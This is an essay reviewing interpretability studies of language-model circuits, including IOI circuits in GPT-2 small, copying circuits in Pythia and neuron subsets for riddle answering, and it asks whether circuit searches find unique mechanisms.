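Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits, A and B, from backup heads, which mostly become important after something else fails. They say that A and B are both active in normal operation and that each supports the task independently. If so, B should keep working when A is removed. But the network without A scores 46.2%, although it still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections. Wang and colleagues described an imaginary network with two identical sub-circuits, in which removing one left the answer intact.

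B could fail here because it needs the 96 connections it shares with A, or because the other 30,140 connections, which are absent when B runs alone, interfere with it. The training objective encourages both, since it rewards circuits whose removal breaks the network.

There is evidence for each explanation. The researchers searched the 11 common connections for the smallest set that still did the task, and found three. Deleting these three from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, so the shared connections matter. Deleting them from the full network lowered it to 31.2%, well below chance, so something in the remaining connections pushes towards the wrong name. A simple experiment would help to weigh the two explanations by deleting A from the network, restoring only the 96 shared connections, and measuring how much accuracy returns.

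Searches that barred the three core connections never reached 80% on IOI, but they succeeded when the researchers split the task by word order and searched separately for each half. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the core is not indispensable, but the split makes the task much easier. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore score 100% on either half by copying the name in a fixed place, without detecting which name occurs twice. Success on the separate halves doesn't show that a circuit can perform IOI without the core.

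### A circuit with three connections

The three core connections form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain answers 86.7% of the sentences correctly. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the correct name's logit in the intact network.

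Zeroing probably explains the reversal. The circuit cuts the head's query and key inputs. Every position then matches equally well, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all $n$ tokens. As the work on copy suppression found, this head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. Suppose it lowers a token's logit by $c$ for a full unit of attention. "Mary" appears once and "John" twice, so

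$$\text{logit difference} = -\frac{c}{n} - \left(-\frac{2c}{n}\right) = \frac{c}{n}$$

The result is positive, and the circuit prefers "Mary". If this is right, the circuit solves the task by lowering each name's score according to how often the name occurs. In the intact network, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. The ablation changes the head's role without changing its weights.

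Chen and colleagues also cut the three connections from the otherwise complete network:

| Core connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They cite the single cuts as evidence that no component is essential. The double cuts suggest a different conclusion, because none of the supposed alternatives takes over even though the network still has 32,489 connections.

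A single chain can't explain this pattern. Cutting any link stops whatever flows along the whole chain, so a second cut should do no further harm unless the links also serve other routes. Some do, since the first MLP block feeds nearly everything after it, but the middle link feeds only head 10.7. Once the head's direct connection to the output is gone, the middle link can affect the answer only through the last few components of the network, and it is hard to see how cutting it as well could cause a further drop of 68 percentage points. The results resemble the earlier example of an output that needs any two of three components, which would suit three parallel routes better than one chain. Perhaps zeroing two connections puts the network into a state that no sentence produces, or perhaps the measurement is wrong. Someone should repeat the experiment using values from other sentences instead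 of zeros before anyone builds on the result.

### Does the search find circuits or make them?

The three-connection circuit raises a more general concern about mask searches, which adjust thousands of on/off choices until the remaining parts of the model give the right answers. Because this is a form of training, it can produce a circuit that the model never used.

Deleting weights from a random network can be enough to make it work. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a search through a large image classifier with random weights. The search only selected which weights to keep, without changing any, but the resulting subnetwork matched a smaller trained classifier on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Shen, Yao and colleagues did the same for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). With a trained embedding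 layer, the subnetworks they selected reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another. Apart from that embedding layer, these networks were untrained, so the search had no existing translation mechanism to find.

The comparison is inexact because those searches chose among individual weights, which gave them far more freedom than a choice among 32,491 connections. But picking the likelier of two names is also far easier than translating a sentence. A good control would run the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights, or reward the search for finding circuits that choose the wrong name. If it still reached 100%, perfect accuracy would be weak evidence about the trained model. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar control on flexible mappings and found that they could align an IOI algorithm perfectly with random networks.

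The replacement value also affects how much the circuits vary. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with values from corrupted sentences and varied only the order in which it tested the heads of each layer, the circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 of these appeared in every run. With zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and only 302 appeared in every run. Much of the variety comes from testing the circuit while all connections outside it carry zeros.

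The experiments show that perfect accuracy under zeroing doesn't identify a unique circuit, although researchers have used similar scores to argue that they have found the mechanism. The experiments don't, however, establish that GPT-2 small runs two IOI mechanisms side by side.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Makou and colleagues, shares an author with the Chen study but interprets differences between circuits in nearly the opposite way. The researchers studied literal copying, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They kept this rule fixed and varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control set that sampled words in proportion to their natural frequency. For each of these five conditions, they used ACDC with values from corrupted inputs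 to extract three circuits from each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Extracting all 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, as they would if they were specialised, but the difference was small. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands, so repeating the search on new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band.

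To test whether the differences between the circuits affected accuracy, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found only in one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the other conditions, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. Connections that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

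Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core that worked about as well as a full circuit. In the four larger models, this core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the full circuit and a stricter core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. As one would expect, the stricter core in the 1.4-billion-parameter model included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the text to the token they should copy, as induction heads do.

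Whole circuits did not always transfer as well. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. The researchers attributed this asymmetry to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits had more connections. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry mostly reversed. The main result also held on this task, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over to other bands.

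### Could the test have detected two mechanisms?

A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore built a case in which they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to follow a cue at the start of the prompt, which determined whether the model had to copy a token from earlier in the text or ignore the text and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers.

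| Comparison | Overlap of connections | Result of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 79% | Accuracy ratio of 0.999 |
| Circuits for different rules | 21% (14% from size alone) | No benefit from rule-specific connections |

The same procedure detected the difference in all six models, so the result on copying is not due to a test that always reports similarity.

However, this control is easier than the case in dispute because its two rules give different answers to the same text, so a circuit for one rule is bound to fail on the other. If a model instead had two quite different ways of copying that both worked for every word, a circuit for either would transfer perfectly, and the test would indicate one mechanism. The researchers recognise this in their discussion, which is more cautious than the "one mechanism" in their title. They say they have direct evidence that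 the search is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same work. Their results are consistent with the model having several independent pathways but do not establish that it does, and they say that deciding this would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

Their interchange experiments don't settle it either. When they copied the internal state from a run on one sentence into a run on another, the answer transferred at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, whether or not the two sentences were in the same band. But they copied the state at the layer where this worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At the last layer the state already contains the answer, so copying it would change the output no matter how the model had reached that answer.

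Changing the form of the sentences gives a different result from changing the frequency of the words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, such as IOI with three people, using 600 prompts to find the circuit for each variant. Circuits stayed faithful on other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested, and in some pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant's sentences. The paper treats these pairs as the strongest evidence that a task can involve several mechanisms. They are certainly evidence that a task's name doesn't determine its circuit. But a circuit can also fail to transfer because the search left out a connection that only the new sentences need, as happened when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in IOI.

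Agreement between searches does not show that a circuit is unique. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, three searches with different random seeds and different prompts found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. But if two sets of connections would do the task equally well, a ranking method such as EAP-IG, which the researchers used, will keep returning whichever ranks higher. The researchers also found that ablating the top 20 connections did more damage than ablating any of the other sets of 20 they tried. However, they took those sets from lower in the same ranking, so the comparison tested the ranking more than it tested alternatives to the circuit.

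### Counting components or counting connections

How similar two circuits look depends heavily on whether one counts connections or components. A and B share 4.1% of their connections but 64% of their components. Much of the overlap in components is expected by chance, since A includes 68% of the network's components and B includes 73%, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. Still, A and B run through many of the same heads in GPT-2 and differ mostly in which connections between those heads they keep.

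Whether a test patches nodes or connections also affects how faithful a circuit seems. Suppose a circuit uses 2 of a head's 100 outgoing connections. A connection-level test keeps those 2 and patches the other 98. A node-level test keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit, so the measured faithfulness includes the effects of 98 connections that the search rejected.

Makou and colleagues ran node-level and connection-level tests on the strict core, the connections that all five conditions share. Accuracy was higher in the node-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. The largest model is the extreme case because its strict core lacks many connections that it needs. Yet this obviously broken circuit scores higher in the node-level test than the full circuits do in the connection-level test,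 where they average 88%. Researchers who compare circuits only at node level could easily miss both the differences between them and a circuit that doesn't work.

Studying smaller units can also reveal differences between tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits of whole components overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, and that the effects of ablating them aren't specific to either task. It finds that circuits of individual neurons are task-specific. A head that appears in two circuits may do something that every task needs, so shared components are weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

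### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz instead tested all the alternatives within one small group of neurons, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Removing 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" and cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons. The result left open whether all 18 were necessary and whether other neurons could have done the same.

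Yavuz's version of the riddle asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Answering takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that three small models could answer. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full riddle. An intervention flips the answer if the model then ranks the intermediate name, Simba, above Scar.

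Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, and Yavuz measured them all for every question.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King riddle | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest subset on other flipped questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

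Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The groups that did flip one were specific to their riddle, unlike the capital-city neurons in Yavuz's other study. They lowered the model's margin for the right answer by more than 150% on their own riddle, but typically by only 9% to 18% on a different one.

The whole selected group was therefore rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two parts with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data and presents the pattern as exploratory.

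Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by exactly 1. If the margin is 5, any 6 neurons can flip the answer, so the group splits into two halves that can each flip it alone. If the margin is 6, a flip takes 7 neurons, and any two sets of 7 out of 12 must overlap. Whether the group contains separate alternatives therefore depends on the margin, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz's neurons fit this picture fairly well, since the sum of their individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

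The result also concerns changing an answer rather than producing it, and four neurons that can push the model from Scar to Simba may not be the ones that normally work out Scar. Part of the effect is disruption, because values from unrelated riddles also lowered the margin a good deal. The counts also depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected. The selection favoured neurons that matter individually, and other neurons might also work. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their logits and didn't check what text each one made the model write. The four-neuron subsets that Yavuz did check on the Lion King riddle in Qwen all shared two neurons.

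### Many mechanisms or one?

The three studies agree that a single search doesn't identify the circuit for a task, but *CircuitKIT*, from July 2026, still defines a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses". The studies differ on what the alternative circuits are. Chen and colleagues see computation as spread over many competing, partly redundant mechanisms, while Makou and colleagues see the circuits as different samples of one computation.

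Part of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. If a network has 12 parallel routes that each add 1 to the logit difference, any route alone makes the difference positive, so a test of accuracy would find 12 perfect circuits with nothing in common. A test of how much of the logit difference each route recovers would give each one 1/12, and it would be natural to say that the network computes a single sum. To count as 12 mechanisms, the routes would have to not only get the answer right but also compute it in different ways, or at least keep working when the others are removed.

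By that standard, these studies offer weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Neither A nor B still works when the other is removed. The copying circuits differ mainly in connections that help with every kind of word. Yavuz's separate subsets are what one would expect from neurons whose effects roughly add. But this doesn't show that there is always one mechanism. The backup heads in IOI show that different components can do related work, and none of these studies used a test that could rule out two complete mechanisms with the same output.

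### Does uniqueness matter?

Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers should care that different circuits can explain the same behavior. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the model, even if another explanation does this equally well. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

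Two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every possible experiment, but rival circuits are rarely so closely matched. Circuits that give the same answers on a set of test sentences may differ on the next one. If the three-connection circuit works by making frequent names less likely, it should output "John" when "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" on average in such sentences. On the pragmatic view, this is a reason to reject the circuit as an account of the model, as long as prediction includes sentences beyond the original templates. Researchers could probably settle many apparent ties by testing the candidate circuits on more varied inputs and under more interventions.

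Ties that survive all of that are less worrying for predicting the model, since the remaining candidates give the same predictions. How much they matter for control depends on the goal. Any of Yavuz's sufficient subsets will do for changing the answer to one riddle. But disabling one mechanism that produces a behaviour, however well understood, doesn't ensure that the model can no longer produce it. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway without settling whether it is the only one, and that even a validated mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control. A researcher who wants to rule out a behaviour mainly needs to know whether alternative mechanisms exist, and only experiments that remove one circuit and look for what takes its place can reveal them.
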